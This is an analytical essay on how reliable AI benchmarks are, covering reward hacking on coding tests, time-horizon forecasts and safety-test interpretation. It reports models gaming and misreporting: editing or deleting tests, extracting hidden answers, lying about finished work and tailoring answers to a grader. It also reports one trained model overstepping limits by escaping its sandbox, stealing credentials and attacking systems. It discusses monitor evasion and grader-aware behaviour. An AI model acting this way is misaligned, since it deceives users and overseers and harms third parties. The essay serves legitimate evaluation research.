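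| Change, on conflicting tasks | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions in place of loose ones, LiveCodeBench | 92% → 1% | over 85% → 33% |
| An option to stop and ask for human help, SWE-bench | 54% → 9% | 49% → 12% |

The strict instructions told the model to stop and explain if it found a faulty test, so both changes gave it an acceptable way to finish without passing. METR's added instructions didn't give o3 that option, which may be why they made so little difference, though the tasks were different too. The option to stop helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

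These rates measure how readily a model cheats when honest work has failed. They don't measure how many passes on the ordinary SWE-bench are dishonest, because its tasks usually have an honest solution and the model can't see the grader's tests. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero. Letting models submit again after a failure raised their average pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised cheating on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%.

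More capable models generally cheated more in this study, but newer Claude models cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Figures for 2026 also show some improvement. According to *Reward Hacking*, a set of online notes on an Anthropic report, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, and on 20.0% when told not to, compared with 45.0% and 37.5% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

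### Whether the habit spreads

Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a developer doesn't control reward hacking. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, they trained a large Claude model on 80 of Anthropic's own environments that they knew to be exploitable. The model learned to cheat in training, then behaved much worse in other situations. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it broke out of its restricted environment, stole login credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It also gave advice on biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader.

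The starting model never made an unauthorised attack. However, it had also had less reinforcement learning of any kind, so this comparison alone doesn't show how much of the change came from the loopholes. Training the same starting model on repaired versions of the 80 environments would separate the two effects.

The model still appeared well behaved when there was no clear grader, or when no misbehaviour would earn a high score. The researchers found no sign that it sabotaged research or tried to preserve itself. The problem is therefore hard to detect, because the usual behaviour checks may not include anything the model treats as a grader.

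Qi and colleagues tentatively suggest that reward hacking in training contributed to recent incidents in which models attacked real systems. In one of these, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI models were apparently trying to cheat on their assigned tests, according to Rogero.

Rogero also cites some evidence from everyday use, a study of real coding sessions by the AI research organisation Transluce. Transluce looked for agents that lied about finishing a task or weakened the checks on their work, and judged nearly 2% of sessions to contain severe cases. In these sessions the agent has to convince the user, and a false report of success may be enough.

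### Three time horizons from one set of runs

Cheating can also make an evaluation impossible to interpret. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than for any other public model it had run with the same harness. METR's definition of cheating covers exploiting bugs in the test environment and using methods that the task forbids. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated three 50% time horizons, which differ only in how they treat runs that involved cheating.

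| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take people 16 hours, with two honest successes, three honest failures and five cheats. With β set to 1, the time-horizon formula gives

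*h* = 16 hours × success rate ÷ (1 − success rate)

| Treatment of the five cheats | Success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 2 of 10 (20%) | 4 hours |
| Left out | 2 of 5 (40%) | 11 hours |
| Successes | 7 of 10 (70%) | 37 hours |

Counting cheats as successes measures how often the model can pass by any means. Counting them as failures, which is METR's standard method, measures how often it passes honestly when it is free to cheat. Neither method measures how often it would succeed if it could not cheat, which is what most readers want to know.

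Excluding the attempts where the model cheated comes closest to answering that question, but it works only if the model would have done as well on those attempts without cheating as it did on the others. If it cheats mostly when it is stuck, the excluded attempts are mostly ones it would have failed, and the estimated horizon is too long. In Sol's case, excluding them also left no data for several informative long tasks, so the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

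The 11.3-hour figure could be too low, because Sol might have solved some tasks honestly if it hadn't cheated. It also isn't a safe minimum, because any cheating METR missed still counts as success. The figure of over 270 hours is far outside the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. METR therefore does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

The choice of treatment also affects Sol's rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, whereas the highest figure would put it far ahead of both. METR judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication,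 but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### Finding the answer and recognising the test

A better approach is to close the loophole and rerun the test. Anthropic did this for BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web. In corrections to its report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says an improved check flagged 11 problems that a team of agents had solved in unintended ways. After Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran those problems, the agents still got eight right. The score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Counting all 11 as failures would have given about 85.9%.

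Looking up answers may affect coding scores much more. Rogero reports that Cursor, which makes a code editor, had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro. The reviewing model judged that Opus had retrieved a known fix, rather than worked one out, in 63% of the successful attempts. It may have made mistakes, and Opus might have solved some of those tasks without looking up the fix, as the agents did with most of the BrowseComp problems. Even so, a score that includes so many retrieved fixes is poor evidence of how well a model would handle a new bug.

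A model can also guess what the answer key contains. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a multiple-choice accounting question for which the model calculated $3,300, which wasn't an option. It chose $3,600 as the key's likely answer and left out the details that would have exposed the mismatch. Anthropic found answers this misleading in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored during internal use.

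The company also used AI to summarise about 1.5 million episodes from the last phase of Opus 5's training. The clearest problem was that the model gave confident answers its reasoning didn't support, sometimes after guessing from clues about the problem or the grader. It also engaged in more familiar kinds of reward hacking, such as editing or deleting tests.

Opus 5 mentioned less often than three other recent Claude models that it might be in a test, reversing a trend, and Anthropic doesn't know why. But Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity found cases in which it seemed to be aware of a grader without mentioning one. In one case outside training, Opus 5 opened a web page with a tool that its instructions prohibited. Output from a program that translates internal activity into words suggested that the model was considering how a grader would view this. If a model behaves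 differently when it thinks someone is grading it, its test results may not carry over to ordinary use, and reading its written reasoning won't always reveal the problem.

### Making graders harder to fool

Developers have good reason to fix loopholes, because customers don't want an assistant that deletes failing tests. The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a training task. One researcher warned that a model might search for the solution online or open a later version of the code that already contains the fix. A founder said that making a grader robust takes many rounds of revision. Barber and Denain also say that models got better at avoiding reward hacking over the year before their article, roughly 2025.

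Sol's results show that this progress was uneven, though METR notes that cheating rates also depend on its prompts and task wording. One simple fix is to hide the tests, and another is to let the model read them but not change them. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding tests also lowered honest performance. Read-only tests preserved that performance, but models still wrote code that gave the tests special treatment.

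Punishing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating is risky, because the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. METR suggests instead using the monitor to find loopholes in the scoring code and then fixing the code. Monitors also miss some cheating. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, they caught 86% to 89% of cheating on the short LiveCodeBench problems, but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks.

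A fall in detected cheating could therefore mean that a model cheats less or that it hides its cheating better. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR said it could become more worried if a later model showed much less misbehaviour. Impossible tasks help here because a pass reveals cheating even if no monitor notices it, at least until developers start training on similar tasks.

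## What forecasters and safety teams can conclude from benchmark scores

Forecasters may use benchmark scores to estimate when AI will be able to do a certain job, and safety teams may use them to decide whether a model needs stricter safeguards. The benchmark covers only part of the relevant ability, so both groups have to estimate how much the part it doesn't test matters.

### From a saturated benchmark to a date

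AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes how AI might come to automate its own development within a few years. In the forecast behind it, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimate when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder". This is an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast, and cheaply enough to run 30 copies for every human research engineer. One of their two methods, "benchmarks and gaps", has four steps:

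1. Estimate when AI will saturate a benchmark of AI research tasks.
2. List what the benchmark leaves out, and turn each omission into a milestone harder than the one before.
3. Estimate how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress.
4. Add up the gaps, then shorten the total to allow for AI speeding up AI research.

Lifland and Jurkovic used METR's RE-Bench but left out two of its seven tasks, because models could do well on one by luck and Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept cheating on the other. They defined saturation as an average score of 1.5, which they thought the best human could reach with eight hours per task. The best model at the time scored about 0.6, and an S-shaped curve fitted to earlier scores reached 1.5 in 2026.

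The table gives the original median estimates for the gaps, in months. The last column combines the views of two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch.

| What the benchmark leaves out | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work without tests or clear instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
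| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| The specific projects of an AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Superhuman speed and low cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Total | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The third gap is between tasks that a program can grade and tasks that it can't, and the forecasters' estimates of it differed by a factor of six. The FutureSearch forecasters noted that AI agents had checked their RE-Bench scores 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts, so losing the scoring program might hurt the agents more. Jurkovic used METR's messiness ratings and found that success on messier tasks had lagged behind success on cleaner ones by 7 to 15 months. He expected models to close much of this gap as they learned to do longer projects.

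Lifland's 80% interval for the same gap ran from 0.8 to 45 months. He got it by guessing three ranges, asking OpenAI's o3-mini to combine them, and checking that the answer seemed about right. He acknowledged the uncertainty. He also said that progress on easily graded tasks had repeatedly surprised him, while the effects outside benchmarks had been smaller than he expected.

### When one gap doubles

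Lifland's medians can show how much one wrong estimate matters. Suppose AI saturates the benchmark at the start of 2027 and progress continues at its 2024 pace.

| Change to Lifland's estimates | Total gap in months | Superhuman coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 | July 2030 |
| The gap for connected projects doubles | 43.9 | August 2030 |
| The gap for work without tests doubles | 48.5 | January 2031 |
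| The gap for month-long tasks doubles | 60.5 | January 2032 |
| The gap for work without tests is 45 months | 81.5 | October 2033 |

The actual model drew each gap at random from its range, thousands of times, and let progress speed up along the way. If AI had already doubled the pace of research, six extra months of work would push the forecast date back by only three months.

Training aimed at the benchmark can also make this method inaccurate. Suppose developers buy thousands of tasks like RE-Bench's and saturate it six months sooner, without getting any closer to a superhuman coder. Closing the remaining gaps then takes six months longer, so a forecaster who uses the earlier saturation date with the old gap estimates will predict the superhuman coder six months too soon.

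### Objections to the method

*Comments on AI 2027* objects that people are bad at guessing which abilities a job requires, so they discover new gaps once AI has closed the ones they listed. According to a reply on the same page, it was usually clearer with earlier benchmarks that solving them would leave AI far from superhuman coding, though history is still a warning, since some people once thought a machine would need general intelligence to master chess. The model does include a gap for "anything else", but it is 5.5 months, only 13% of Lifland's total, which is small if the objection is right.

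The benchmark also had less influence on the forecast than the method's name suggests. The fitted curve pointed to 2026, but the simulation used each forecaster's own range of dates, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The curve also depended on an assumed maximum score of about 2.0. If the true maximum were below 1.5, AI would never saturate the benchmark as the forecast defined saturation. Lifland replied that the assumption was reasonable because existing solutions already scored 1.0 and people could clearly improve on them. He also defended using judgement to adjust a fitted curve, but agreed that the model might do just as well without the RE-Bench step.

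The most technical objection concerns the first gap, month-long tasks. Lifland gave a 45% chance that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10% less time than the one before. With a first doubling of three months, the middle of his range, the time needed for endless doublings is

3 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 3 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 30 months

On this curve, the time horizon becomes infinite after 30 months of progress, regardless of where it starts or what horizon the job requires. Lifland argued that some acceleration is plausible because going from one-month to two-month tasks may require fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. In a May 2025 revision, he let the acceleration start later and made its strength uncertain. These and other changes, mainly a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, moved his median forecast for the superhuman coder from December 2028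 to March 2030.

### The forecasters' method in 2026

The forecasters replaced both of their original methods in December 2025. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than before, largely because the forecasters expected less help from AI before then. The new milestone was an "automated coder", which arrives when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

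This model relied on METR's time horizons, so the forecasters had to decide how long a horizon an automated coder needs. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, cut his estimate from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because of this change and faster growth in time horizons. Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

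The required horizon is uncertain. In 2025, Lifland's 80% interval for a superhuman coder ran from one month to 1,200 years on an extended version of METR's tasks. That range spans almost 14 doublings, which would take about five years at 4.5 months each. The assumed acceleration matters even more. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing this parameter alone could move the AI Futures Model's date from 2028 to 2049. It suggests estimating uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up people's work, because even rough estimates would narrow the range.

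AI Futures Project adopted uplift as its preferred measure later in 2026, alongside AI companies' revenue and the time horizon. In the simplest version, the part of uplift above 1 doubles at a steady rate:

months to go = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. These give 5 × log₂(19 ÷ 1), or about 21 months. If an automated coder needs an uplift of 40, the forecast rises only to 26 months. But if the uplift now is 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, the forecast is 44 months. So the new method depends less on guessing what the final milestone requires and more on measuring how much AI helps today.

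The three measures gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. But they acknowledged that they may have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their existing views. Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before finalizing his estimates for it. The agreement would be better evidence if the inputs had come from people who didn't know each other's answers.

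### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters can overestimate benchmark scores and still underestimate how useful AI will be. The AI blog Planned Obsolescence reviewed its author's December 2024 predictions for the end of 2025. She had somewhat overestimated benchmark scores and greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue. This is one person's record for one year, but it goes against the common view that people underestimate scores and overestimate usefulness.

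Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found a similar overestimate for SWE-bench Verified. The median forecast was 88%, and the best score at the end of the year was 81%. Some forecasters had expected rapid progress because labs optimise for this benchmark, and some had expected scores to level off at around 90%. OpenAI's later audit implied that a model could reach only about 84% without guessing or recalling hidden details. The median forecast was therefore higher than a model was likely to reach without doing either, but forecasters could have learned this only by checking the tests.

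Progress has been closer to the pace forecast in AI 2027. According to AI Futures Project, events have moved at 70% to 90% of that pace, depending on which measures are included. The organisation is assessing its own forecast, but it lists the predictions that were wrong, such as a Chinese government takeover of the country's leading AI projects by mid-2026.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

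AI companies face a similar measurement problem when they assess whether their models could greatly accelerate AI research. Anthropic's models saturated the automated tests it had used for this. In its 2026 system cards, the company turned to staff surveys and a test of whether AI makes research progress twice as fast. These reflect research acceleration more directly than a score on short research tasks does, but they are harder to measure.

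AI Futures Project uses Anthropic's surveys to estimate how fast uplift is growing. In September 2025, the median answer among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code was that AI made them 1.25 times as fast. By April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview, the average answer was 4 times as fast. The gain over working without AI grew from 0.25 to 3, a factor of 12, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was unusually strong for its release date.

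The two results are not fully comparable, since one is a median for selected users and the other is a geometric mean. Staff may also exaggerate the gain. The forecasters argue that this wouldn't affect the doubling time unless the exaggeration had grown. That holds if people always overstate the gain by the same proportion, but they may have become more enthusiastic as the tools improved. Self-reports can even get the direction of the effect wrong, since the developers in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

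An accurate report of fourfold coding speed would still not mean that AI progress had doubled. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding and half on work that AI doesn't speed up. Their overall speed is then

1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/4) = 1.6 times the old speed

Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that better algorithms accounted for half of AI progress in 2024 and more computing power for the other half. If algorithms improve 1.6 times as fast and computing power grows as before, total progress is (1.6 + 1) ÷ 2 = 1.3 times as fast. The real speedup could be smaller, because researchers who write experiments faster still have to wait for computers to run them. For this reason, Lifland and Jurkovic thought a 50% rise in researchers' productivity might speed up algorithmic progress by only 15%.

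AI might also help choose what to study, which automatic tests have mostly left out. AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, the ability to judge which ideas and experiments are promising. But the tasks were verifiable, so the result may not extend to questions whose value takes years to become clear.

### Fifteen minutes or eleven hours

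OpenAI has published a chart of its models' performance on real internal research tasks. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, read it as showing a time horizon of about 15 minutes at 80% success. By METR's standard method, GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was 11.3 hours, about 45 times as long. The two figures use different units, so this ratio doesn't mean that models are 45 times worse at real research than at METR's tasks.

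The first difference is the success rate, since METR's figure is for 50% success. With β set to 1 in the time-horizon formula, a model with a one-hour horizon at 50% success has a 15-minute horizon at 80%.

The second is whose time is measured. METR hired engineers who had never seen the code. Witkin points out that on a set of issues from METR's own software, these engineers took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. If OpenAI measured its tasks by how long its own staff would need, one hour of staff time could be 5 to 18 hours for the engineers METR hired, a range that includes 11.3 hours.

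The two measurements may still differ. The ratio comes from issues in one organisation's code, and it probably shrinks for longer tasks, because newcomers have time to learn the code. METR's suite also contains only tasks that a program can score, and about a third of the tasks in HCAST, its largest source of longer tasks, have public solutions. Both could make the suite's horizons longer than those for a lab's internal work. Greenblatt estimates that horizons are two to three times shorter on internal work than on METR's suite, which also suggests a real gap, but one much smaller than 45-fold.

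A lab could measure the gap by having outside engineers and its own staff do the same sample of internal tasks, then testing one model on that sample and on METR's suite. Even without this comparison, the lab could track how fast models were improving at its internal tasks by testing successive models on the same ones.

### Ruling a danger out and ruling it in

Safety teams can rule out a danger when a model fails a test that any dangerous model would pass. To confirm a danger, they need a test that only a dangerous model would pass, and few tests serve both purposes well.

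Suppose a team believes there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. It gives the model a written test that 95% of dangerous models and 60% of harmless ones would pass. The table shows how each result should change the team's estimate.

| Test result | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| No test yet | 20% |
| Pass | 28% |
| Fail | 3% |
| Fail, with a poor harness | 12.5% |

A pass does little to change the estimated chance that a model is dangerous, because many harmless models can also answer the questions. A failure nearly rules out the danger, provided the team has drawn out the model's full ability. The last row assumes a harness so poor that only 60% of dangerous models and 30% of harmless ones would pass.

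How the team should act depends on how much harm each mistake would do. A score that overstates the danger may lead the company to delay a release or block legitimate users, such as vaccine researchers, while a score that understates it may lead the company to release a model that helps someone do serious harm. If the second mistake is 20 times as harmful as the first, safeguards are worthwhile whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above about 5%. In that case, the team should add safeguards if the model passes the test, even though it is probably harmless, or if it fails with a poor harness. The team can leave them out if the model fails a well-run test.

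Saturation makes such a test useless, because once harmless models pass as often as dangerous ones, a pass leaves the estimate at 20%. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis that found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks, meaning that those 29 barely separated the leading models. Most of the benchmarks were not safety tests, but a safety team that relies on written questions has the same problem.

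OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, rates a model "High" for biology if it can give people with only basic training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. A low score on written virology questions can help rule this out, since a model that can't answer them is unlikely to be much help. A high score doesn't show that a model meets the threshold, because the threat also depends on what a novice can do in a laboratory. Once models had outscored expert virologists, the questions could no longer help rule out the danger. The laboratory trial with novices measured something much closer to the threshold, but it was too small to rule out a large benefit.

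In cybersecurity, one way for a model to reach the framework's "Critical" level is to find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them, without human help. It is easier for a test to show that a model has this ability than to show that it doesn't. A model that breaks into realistic copies of several such systems through flaws nobody knew about has shown most of the ability in the definition, and it can't have memorised the answers. But a model that finds nothing in a week might succeed with a better harness or ten times the computing budget.

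These decisions also depend on who bears the consequences of a mistake. Unnecessary safeguards lose the developer money, while much of the harm from a missed danger would fall on other people. Outsiders usually learn the results from the developer's own system card. Ulurmak and Kurban treat system cards as authoritative about the testing procedure the developer says it followed, but not as independent evidence of how safe the model is compared with others.

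### What could replace public benchmarks

Forecasters and safety teams could rely more on private tests, expert review, open-ended real work, randomised trials and data on how people use AI. The table compares these methods, with studies from earlier sections as examples of their scale.

| Measure | Cost and speed | Example of sample size | How easily developers could train on it |
|---|---|---|---|
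| Private tests | Expensive to write, then quick and cheap to run | 150 tasks in FrontierCode | Easily, by buying similar tasks |
| Expert review | Skilled labour for every answer, so days or weeks | 296 patches in METR's study of maintainers | Fairly easily, by training a model to imitate the reviewers |
| Open-ended real work | Expensive to collect and to judge | 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index | With difficulty, until someone builds a reliable grader |
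| Randomised trials | Expensive, and often take months | 246 issues from 16 developers, or 153 laboratory novices | Hardly at all |
| Usage data | Cheap and continuous for whoever holds the data | More than 100,000 GitHub developers | Very easily, because every conversation can provide a signal |

Private tests are the easiest replacement for a public benchmark. They prevent models from memorising the answers, but developers can still train models for the test's format. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* says that labs can't train directly on a test but commonly pay thousands to millions of dollars for new data that looks practically identical. A developer needs only a few published examples or a description of the task to order similar data. Replacing the tasks regularly doesn't solve this problem if the new ones follow the same pattern.

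Expert reviewers can detect faults that a program would miss, but their decisions are also useful training data. A developer who collects enough of them can build a reward model and optimise against it, which Gao and colleagues found can eventually make the real quality worse. It would be harder to optimise for the decisions of reviewers who haven't provided training data and whose criteria the developer doesn't know.

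Open-ended work is harder to train on because it is hard to grade. A lab can't easily run thousands of training attempts on a 29-hour architecture project if a person has to judge each one. This becomes less of an obstacle as language models get better at judging. Suppliers are already building training environments for office work, and a marking scheme written for an evaluation could serve as the first version of a training grader.

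Usage data has by far the largest samples, but it is the easiest to optimise. A company can see which answers users approve of and which versions of a model keep them coming back, so it can train on those signals or use them to choose between versions. Chatbot Arena's votes showed how this can favour answers that please people over answers that help them. Revenue is harder to raise with a flattering style alone, because business customers eventually check what they are paying for. But revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company devotes to customers, and AI Futures Project notes that its revenue method doesn't directly model factors like how computing power is allocated.

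Staff surveys are too small and infrequent to train on, but the people answering them may know what depends on the result. Staff have a reason to exaggerate if a high answer would make the company seem successful, and to understate if it would trigger costly safeguards and delay a release. The answers would be easier to check if surveys asked for completed work and dates as well as an overall multiplier.

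Randomised trials are the hardest tests to train a model on, because a trial gives one result after months of work, while reinforcement learning needs a score for each of many thousands of attempts. A developer could train on tasks similar to those in a trial, but the model would still have to help real people do the work to succeed. The main drawback is that trials are slow, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time a six-month trial ends. A small trial may also be unable to distinguish a large benefit from none. Safety teams can't wait for a trial before every release, but they can use occasional trials to check whether a high score on their faster tests still corresponds to real help.
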